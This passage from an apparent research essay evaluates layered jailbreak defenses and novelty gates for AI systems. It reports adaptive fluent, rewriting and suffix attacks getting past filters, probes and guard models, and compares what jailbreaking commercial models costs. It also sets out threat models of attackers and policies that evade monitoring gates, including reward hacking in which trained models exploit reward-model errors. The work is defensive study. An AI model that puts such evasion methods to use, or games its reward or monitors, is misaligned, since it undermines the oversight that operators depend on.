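The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts with the gibberish suffix and none of the 100 fluent ones. The token-anomaly statistic blocked no prompts from either set. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form but none of the 300 fluent attack prompts.

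Only the guard model stopped the fluent attack, and it did little against the rewriting attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the rewriting attempts still failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard. Searches against a layer started from prompts that had already worked on the unprotected model, so the table somewhat understates what each layer contributes. The refusal-priming prompt was the most effective layer against rewriting, although it had been useless against the fluent attack. Each request got only 24 tries, so a longer search might get past this prompt too.

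An operator who had tested only the fluent attack would have kept the guard model and dropped the priming prompt. Rankings of commercial models also change with the attack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports tests of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. Attack success against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73% when attackers could continue over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate, about 8%, over several turns.

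### Why the layers seem to fail together

Apart from the guard model, the layers had a strong tendency to miss the same requests under the fluent attack. Across their 15 pairs, the correlation between which requests got past one layer and which got past the other ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. One possible explanation is that these layers have the same blind spots.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this by attacking the bare model three times and comparing the runs. Successes in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, even though there were no safeguards that could share a blind spot. No pair of layers exceeded that average by more than 0.03, well within the variation between runs. Most of the correlation arose because attacks on Vicuna succeeded more easily for some requests than for others. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the bare model removed 71% of the correlation.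 Eckhardt and Lee identified such variation in difficulty as a cause of coinciding failures, and here it came mainly from the target model and the requests.

To measure joint misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every layer on the 800 final prompts from all the searches in one run. The guard model blocked 786 of them, the middle-layer probe 30, the token-anomaly statistic 7, and the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe none. The misses of the filter and the early-layer probe were perfectly correlated, but only because neither layer blocked any prompts. We can't infer from that correlation how they would behave with stricter thresholds or against a different attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the bare model in any such comparison to make idle layers easy to recognize.

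A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but hardly any of those would have produced a harmful answer. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but these included prompts that would have succeeded. This is the best result in the study for a layer resembling a novelty gate. However, the statistic blocked none of the fluent prompts designed to evade it, so it helped against attackers who hadn't planned for it.

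### Attacking the assembled stack

Any layer in the stack can block a prompt. An operator who has tested each layer separately might predict the stack's breach rate by counting the requests that got past every layer in those tests. The table compares this prediction with the measured result of the fluent attack on Vicuna.

| Stack | Predicted breach rate | Best single layer | Measured breach rate |
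|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The guard model dominates the full stack, and 300 attempts are too few to show whether the other six layers add anything to it. Without the guard model, the prediction was too low every time, by 7 to 10 percentage points. No pair of layers did better than the stronger layer alone.

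Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic had almost no effect on fluent prompts and still showed a gap of 7 points. Randomness in the attack search is a more likely cause. Two attack runs on the model without safeguards, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about 67% of requests. An operator who mistook those runs for tests of two layers would predict a breach rate of 67%, when the true rate is 74%. Whatever the cause, combining the results of separate tests makes a stack look safer than it is.

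The six-layer result is more encouraging. Together, six layers that were weak against this attack lowered the breach rate to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them. That improvement is less than half of what was expected from the separate tests, and the 95% intervals of the two rates overlap. The two filters probably contributed little. The token-anomaly statistic added nothing to the aggregator when they were tested as a pair, and the likelihood filter blocked none of the 800 shared prompts. The gain more likely came from combining the aggregator and the priming prompt, which both change what the model generates, but Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't attack that pair on its own.

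The gain didn't appear on Llama-2, where the six-layer stack had a breach rate of 6.3%, compared with 5.3% for the priming prompt alone and a predicted 1.3%. None of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded on Llama-2, but only 15% had succeeded against the bare model.

An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and it sometimes labeled the same answer differently. A human reviewer labeled more answers harmful than the grader did, and using the reviewer's labels would raise the success rates by up to 6 percentage points. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they matter for differences of a few points between weak layers.

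### False refusals caused by stacking

The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts. If layers only blocked prompts, it would have refused just the 60 that at least one layer refused on its own. The other 23 had passed every layer when tested separately. On 400 harmless requests chosen to test for excessive refusals, the stack refused 99.5%, compared with a predicted 90%.

Layers that change what the model generates can cause such extra refusals. The priming prompt makes the target more cautious, and the aggregator garbles the request. Vicuna might answer under either condition alone but refuse under both. The six-layer stack without the guard model performed especially poorly, refusing 82% of the harmless prompts while still letting through 57% of the attacks. The guard model alone refused 26% of the harmless prompts and let through 3% of the attacks.

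A novelty gate that reads the original input should not cause this kind of interaction, so an operator can separately measure how many harmless prompts it blocks. In this test, neither the likelihood filter nor the token-anomaly statistic blocked any. The 8% in their rows are prompts that Vicuna itself refused. But a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary instructions doesn't hold for other traffic, as with Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations. The middle-layer probe, set to the same 1% target, blocked 26% of the harmless prompts.

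### What closing off one method is worth

The likelihood filter can look worthless or valuable depending on which attack we consider. It didn't stop the fluent attack, but it reduced the success of the gibberish suffix from 32% to zero at no measured cost to honest users. (The experiment used one fixed suffix, so it doesn't show that the filter would stop every attack with gibberish in it.)

When a safeguard closes off one method, the attacker moves to the cheapest one left. Let $c_j$ be the average cost of a success with method $j$, including any accounts lost along the way. Closing method 1 raises the attacker's cost by

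$$
\Delta=\min_{j\neq 1}c_j-\min_j c_j .
$$

This is the same $\Delta$ as in the skeptics' argument, with the inputs grouped by method. In this invented example, a successful attack costs 2 dollars with a copied suffix, 5 dollars with automated rewriting and 500 dollars with an expert's help.

| Methods closed off | Cheapest remaining method | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 5 dollars | 3 dollars |
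| Rewriting | 2 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Both | 500 dollars | 498 dollars |

A filter that closes off the suffix adds 3 dollars to the attacker's cost by itself, but 498 dollars once another safeguard has closed off rewriting. An operator who removes the filter because rewriting gets around it would have to put it back once rewriting is closed off. The filter adds the 498 dollars only if the other safeguard doesn't also stop the suffix, and in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack the guard model did stop it. Next to that guard model, the filter's main advantages are that it is cheaper to run and could serve as a backup.

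We estimate from the experiment that the filter, as the only safeguard, greatly increased the number of trials an attacker needed. Without it, the suffix succeeded on 32% of requests with one attempt each, or about three attempts per success. With the filter, the rewriting attack needed about 100 trial prompts per success and the fluent attack about 1,000. This increase matters mainly on a live service that limits or penalizes trials. A live service can also withhold the model's internal probabilities, which both attacks used.

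The increase is smaller for an attacker who would accept any harmful answer. Vicuna answered 7% of the harmful requests without any attack, so this attacker could expect about one success for every 14 different questions. The filter is most useful against people who can copy a published suffix but can't develop their own attack, and only until someone publishes an equally simple attack that gets past it.

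The US government lifted its restrictions on access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 on June 30, 2026, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. It had imposed them because of a jailbreak related to cybersecurity. The model returned with a new classifier that recognizes certain requests about software vulnerabilities and sends them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests, according to *adversarial tales*, a research blog from the security company F5. Rerouting makes those false alarms less disruptive, since the user can still get an answer. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so the classifier's value depends on how hard it is to find another one.

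### Effort against commercial systems

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one stack on two small models from 2023, using single prompts instead of long conversations. They also chose 1% thresholds, and stricter ones might have made the fluent attack harder but would have raised more false alarms. Newer defenses have had similar trouble, however. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers defeated 12 published language-model defenses, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them.

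An attack's success rate doesn't show how much work the attacker had to do. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) criticizes safety tests for reporting success at a fixed number of queries, and proposes measuring how success rises with the computing power the attacker uses.

Some commercial safeguards now take much more effort to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of biological misuse requests to the older system, and more than 7 hours to find one for the newer system. Companies had added monitoring, but they had also improved safety training and become faster at fixing reported jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from extra layers. The institute found such a jailbreak in every system it tested.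 In 2026, its team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

This protection can be narrow. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same institute, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Some monitoring layers cover only one subject, so they don't slow an attacker who wants help with another.

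To measure what an attack costs, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, worked with the nonprofit FAR.AI to test four models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They called a combination "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one cost about 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 and 278 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one by this method, if any exists, would cost more than 14,000 dollars, and attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defenses. The tests didn't vary the layers within any one model, so they can't confirm that explanation.

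These prices are for an attacker who combines techniques at random. When experts chose the combinations, the share of them that were universal rose from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts had no success against the other two models, but Timm and colleagues left out attacks that, like both of Alotaibi and Ahmed's searches, adapt to a model's responses. An adaptive attacker might therefore pay less than 14,000 dollars.

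Someone looking for dangerous information can also switch to whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak, so if Grok 4.5 can provide the same help, strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do little to make it harder to get. But an attacker who wants patient records from a particular hospital's system has to get past that hospital's own safeguards.

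## Which threat models justify relying on the gate for deference

Including a novelty gate and relying on it are separate decisions. An operator has reason to include a gate when the harm it prevents outweighs the reviews and delays it causes. A system relies on the gate when it would be unacceptably dangerous without it. Relying on the gate takes much better evidence than including it, because overrating the gate then makes the system unsafe, whereas overrating a gate that is only an extra layer wastes some reviews.

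### A test for reliance

Let $\lambda$ be the number of dangerous inputs that arrive per day and $m$ the gate's miss rate on them. Let $q$ be the chance that the other safeguards also fail on an input the gate has missed, $L$ the loss when a dangerous input gets through, and $B$ the harm per day that the operator tolerates. The operator may rely on the gate only if

$$
\lambda\, m\, q\, L\le B .
$$

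The miss rate depends on who or what produces the inputs, so it has to be estimated separately for each opponent. If a system faces several opponents, the sum of their terms has to stay below $B$.

The operator can test whether a system relies on its gate by setting $m=1$, as though the gate accepted everything, and letting $q$ be the other safeguards' miss rate on all dangerous inputs. If the result is still below $B$, the gate is an extra layer that the system does not rely on.

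Of the 10,000 daily inputs in the example, 100 are naturally novel, and the gate misses 10 of them. Suppose a guard model also misses 10 of the 100, including 5 of the gate's misses, so $q=0.5$. A wrong action can be undone for 1,000 dollars, and the operator tolerates 7,500 dollars of damage a day. As before, the gate misses every crafted input and the guard model stops three quarters of them.

| Situation | Wrong actions per day | Daily loss |
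|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone, no attacker | 10 | 10,000 dollars |
| Guard model and gate, no attacker | 5 | 5,000 dollars |
| Guard model and gate, 20 crafted inputs | 10 | 10,000 dollars |
| Guard model and gate, 900 crafted inputs | 230 | 230,000 dollars |

Without an attacker, the gate prevents 5,000 dollars of damage a day and requires 585 reviews, so it is worth including if a review costs less than about 8.50 dollars. The system also relies on the gate to stay within its limit, which the guard model alone exceeds. That reliance is reasonable until someone starts crafting inputs. The gate then still prevents the same 5,000 dollars of damage, so it is still worth including, but the system no longer meets its limit.

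The requirement is much stricter when a wrong action does permanent damage. If the operator tolerates one such action in ten years, the gate can miss at most one in 182,500 naturally novel inputs, but it actually misses one in ten. Suppose instead that only one novel input a month could do permanent damage. There would be 120 such inputs in ten years, and with $q=0.5$ the gate could miss at most one in 60 of them. To show this with 95% confidence, the operator needs to test the gate on 179 dangerous inputs like those the system will meet, and the gate has to catch every one.

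The table gives a verdict for six opponents. All of the verdicts assume a mentor who can handle the deferred inputs.

| Opponent | What has to hold before a system relies on the gate | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | The operator has measured misses on realistic shifts, repeats the test after changes, and has a safe fallback | Yes | Only with a proven low miss rate and strong separate safeguards |
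| Careless users and attackers unaware of the gate | The same, with misses measured on real traffic, and a quick response when a new trick spreads | Yes | Only with a proven low miss rate and strong separate safeguards |
| Black-box attacker with few tries | The gate catches nearly all unaltered harmful inputs, and the attacker has no private copy | Sometimes | No |
| Black-box attacker with many accounts | The operator can link flags across accounts and stop the whole attack | Rarely | No |
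| White-box attacker | No condition that current detectors meet | No | No |
| Policy trained against the gate | A proof that covers the policy's own search, which no practical system has | No | No |

### Natural shift

Developers would rarely deploy a system that did harm during training, so when a deployed system does harm, a likely cause is some difference between training and use. More training can't remove every such difference, and the training data may not determine what the system should do. For example, if a robot learned to make coffee on empty counters, its training didn't cover whether breaking a vase matters. Constant supervision would resolve such cases, but it takes too many people. Researchers who work on generalization and caution therefore want systems to recognize unfamiliar situations and defer by asking for help.

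They accept several limits to this approach. Some failures already occur in training, and others arise when several systems interact, even though each is safe alone. A system with goals of its own might hide its uncertainty to avoid being overruled. The argument also does not show that a particular novelty score can recognize the situations that matter. In video games where the right goal changed subtly after training, elaborate novelty detectors did worse than the simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without solving it.

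Safety engineers already in effect rely on novelty detectors. They write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use under a stated set of operating conditions, called the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues explain that the argument no longer holds once the system leaves those conditions, so the system needs a way to detect when that happens, such as a novelty detector. It can then call a human operator or switch to a fallback with reduced performance.

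Hodge and colleagues criticize researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still allow serious accidents in the remaining 1%, so they recommend redundant monitoring. Each factor in the reliance test is also hard to estimate. Predicting how often a system will leave its design conditions, which determines $\lambda$, is an open problem. The measured miss rate depends heavily on which novel inputs the testers chose, and detectors do much worse on inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, such as a new kind of object with the same texture and shape as a known one.

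Harmless novelty can also trigger the gate. Hodge and colleagues describe a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It could work well under a black ceiling, but a detector that uses the whole image may stop it there. Frequent alarms like this slow the system down and reduce operators' trust in the gate.

An operator can deal with most of these problems by testing the gate on realistic shifts and repeating the tests as the environment changes. The tests should cover sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as crops growing around a farm robot. This works because inputs under natural shift don't respond to the gate, so a test can predict later performance.

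### Careless users and attackers who guess

Careless users send dangerous inputs without meaning harm, and many attackers don't know that a gate exists. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. Most of the strongest attacks on detectors in the research literature depend on gradients, which show how to change an input so that a score falls fastest. Computing a gradient exactly requires white-box access.

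Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case of such an attack. They then studied data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples, which experts had to review by hand. The vast majority were web pages unlike anything in its training data. In a small set of the others, attackers had used tricks known for decades.

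This is good evidence that real attacks often look unfamiliar and that a company can hand thousands of them to experts. It doesn't give a miss rate, because the experts saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain, not those that looked safely familiar. Incident databases have a similar gap, since they list only attacks that someone noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

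Later work on network intrusion supports their view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still finds no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients, and considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model the most practical attack. But simple changes can be enough to evade a detector. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines defenses for language models that look up documents before answering and may be given misleading ones planted by an attacker. The first layer was a set of detectors with fixed, published thresholds, and the attack evaded them without any optimization. So an operator can't assume the gate will stop attackers just because they are unsophisticated.

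The value of $q$ also varies when the last safeguard is a person. When 126 people were shown phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while other pages were easy for most participants to recognize. An operator who relies on users to notice what the gate misses should measure how often they do.

When the harm is reversible, a system can rely on a gate against careless users and attackers who don't know about it, if the operator has measured how often the gate misses on real traffic. That estimate can go out of date as soon as someone publishes a working way to get past the gate.

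### Black-box attackers

An attacker who can make only a few queries has to choose them well. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analyzed, teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, so a limit of 1,000 would have stopped neither. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, which suggests that attackers who take more time can use fewer queries.

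Attacks on deployed services are often harder than published results suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that earlier studies claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that such attacks work less well against real cloud services. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers had measured the attacks. However, a better attack can sometimes overcome practical obstacles. Many services compress the images they receive, which can destroy an attacker's changes. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), an established attack still worked after compression in 27% of cases, while a new one worked in 89%.

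An attacker with ten independent tries against a gate with a 1% miss rate has about a 10% chance of getting past it at least once. If 100 such attackers try each year and the guard model stops three quarters of the inputs that pass the gate, two or three attacks will succeed on average. A bank might accept that many fraudulent payments if it can reverse them, but a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous pathogens couldn't accept that many successful attacks.

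Against an attacker with many accounts, the system relies on the price of accounts and the operator's ability to link them. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, starts with layers meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Its final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so an attacker learns less from each attempt. A novelty gate could be one of those layers, but it would be risky to let the gate alone decide when the system defers.

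### White-box attackers

A system shouldn't rely on any of the image detectors described earlier against an attacker who knows their internals, because the miss rate can approach 100%. Some attacks succeed even against the learners with proven limits on their errors.

An attacker with white-box access to a hosted system may also be able to bypass its gate. In the hospital example, where a doctor or nurse hides an improper request for patient records, Eykholt and colleagues point out that the attacker would probably need help from the hospital's technical staff. But a technician who helped could bypass the detector. Similarly, someone who has downloaded a model together with its gate can delete the gate. In both cases the operator needs protection that the attacker can't switch off, such as limits on what any single employee can do.

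### A policy trained against the gate

Rewarding a policy for getting past the gate turns training into a search for the gate's errors, so a low novelty score can no longer show that a plan is safe. A rule for deferring would then need a guarantee that holds however effective that search is.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved such a guarantee for an idealized agent. The agent considers many world-models, each predicting the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates these by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well become more probable. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total probability. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of these models and picks the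 plan for which this is highest. The closer $\beta$ is to one, the more pessimistic the agent is.

The agent also decides at every step whether to defer. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value $X$ of letting that mentor act in that world. Let $Y$ be the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan, and $Z$ a random positive number. The agent defers if

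$$
X>Y+Z\quad\text{or}\quad Y=0 .
$$

The agent defers when the mentor might do much better than the agent can guarantee in the worst case, or when every plan could be worthless. The decision does not depend on how unusual an input looks.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as some kind of catastrophe, provided that a computer could recognize it within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

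$$
1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} ,
$$

where $\mu$ is the true world-model, $w(\mu)$ is its prior probability and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a second world-model, $\mu_E$, which makes the same predictions as the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its prior probability is $c_E$ times that of the true model, and no evidence can change that ratio before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among the models it considers, and any plan that starts by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers. Nobody has to describe the catastrophe in advance, because the agent's models include a $\mu_E$ for every event within the limits.

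Searching harder for valuable plans doesn't weaken this guarantee, because no plan that starts by causing $E$ can have a good worst-case value while the agent considers $\mu_E$. A learned novelty score has no equivalent guarantee. It is trained on past examples and may rate a catastrophic plan as familiar.

The guarantee depends on the agent's models including the true one. If they don't, $\mu_E$ may be missing too, and the agent can become confident in models that are wrong about $E$. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of one in a million and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires $1-\beta=10^{-11}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that the evidence raises the true model's probability before the agent takes over.

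The paper also states that nobody can compute the agent's decisions unless the class of models is very simple. Its results on performance and deferring apply in the long run, without specifying how long that takes. The theorem protects only against unprecedented events, so the protection against $E$ ends if the mentor ever causes it.

A practical system might replace the world-models with a few learned models and trust only plans that all of them rate highly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea with reward models, which developers train on people's preferences and use to score a language model's answers. Training can exploit errors in a reward model's scores, as it can with a novelty detector's.

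Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed much more about the outputs of a policy trained on one of them, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Combining five models took advantage of this disagreement. In one test, reward models chose the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger model judged whether the chosen summary was better than the original policy's. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with single reward models, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs.

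The trained models still exploited errors that all the members shared. About 50% of a chat assistant's answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong. Taking the lowest of the five scores, the closest match to Cohen and Hutter's worst-case rule, did worse overall than the other ways of combining them.

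Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's scores tend to reveal uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but not far from its training data, where its members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Training moves the policy toward those regions if the scores there are high. More recent methods mostly aim to reduce the computation ensembles need or to make them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that share most of one network, average the weights of several models, or combine specialized parts within a single model. Sharing a network saves computation but gives up the separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

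One proposal is that future methods should measure how far an answer is from the preference data, which is close to what a novelty detector does. A gate might well flag an assistant that suddenly answers everything with lists. However, once the gate's output affects the reward, training can find outputs that the gate and the reward models all wrongly accept. Developers can create the same pressure themselves if they keep retraining a policy until the gate stops flagging it. They should therefore keep at least one detector out of both training and model selection, so that training doesn't search directly for its errors. That detector could still share the other detectors' errors, so a system shouldn't rely on it.

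### What the mentor has to provide

Even a perfect gate only passes a decision to a mentor, so relying on the gate also means relying on the mentor to be available in time. A doctor can look at a scan tomorrow, but a driver who has been reading may need several seconds to take over a car. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on novelty detection report how long the detector takes, and even fewer consider the worst case. The system also needs something safe to do while it waits, which is harder for an aircraft that has to keep flying than for a delivery robot that can stop.

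The mentor has to be competent on the novel cases the gate sends, even though experts gain their skill from cases that have come up before. The reliance test therefore has to count the dangerous inputs the mentor wrongly approves as well as those the gate misses. In the example with one potentially disastrous input a month, suppose the guard model checks the mentor's approvals and misses half of the bad ones. Even if the gate catches everything, the mentor can wrongly approve at most one in 60 of these inputs if the system is to pass the test.

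What the operator asks the mentor to do also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that someone who only watches a system and intervenes may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. In their design, the mentor chooses the action. A gate that asks the mentor to approve the system's plan loses this advantage.

Finally, the mentor needs enough time. At three minutes each, the 585 daily reviews in the example take about 29 hours, which is work for four people. Suppose the operator employs only enough staff for 300 careful reviews, and they approve the other 285 inputs unread. If the unread inputs are a random selection, about 44 of the 90 dangerous inputs that the gate caught will get past the mentor, more than four times as many as the gate missed. An attacker can make this worse by sending many strange but harmless inputs. A system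 that relies on its gate should therefore treat unread inputs as refused, and the operator has to accept the delays.
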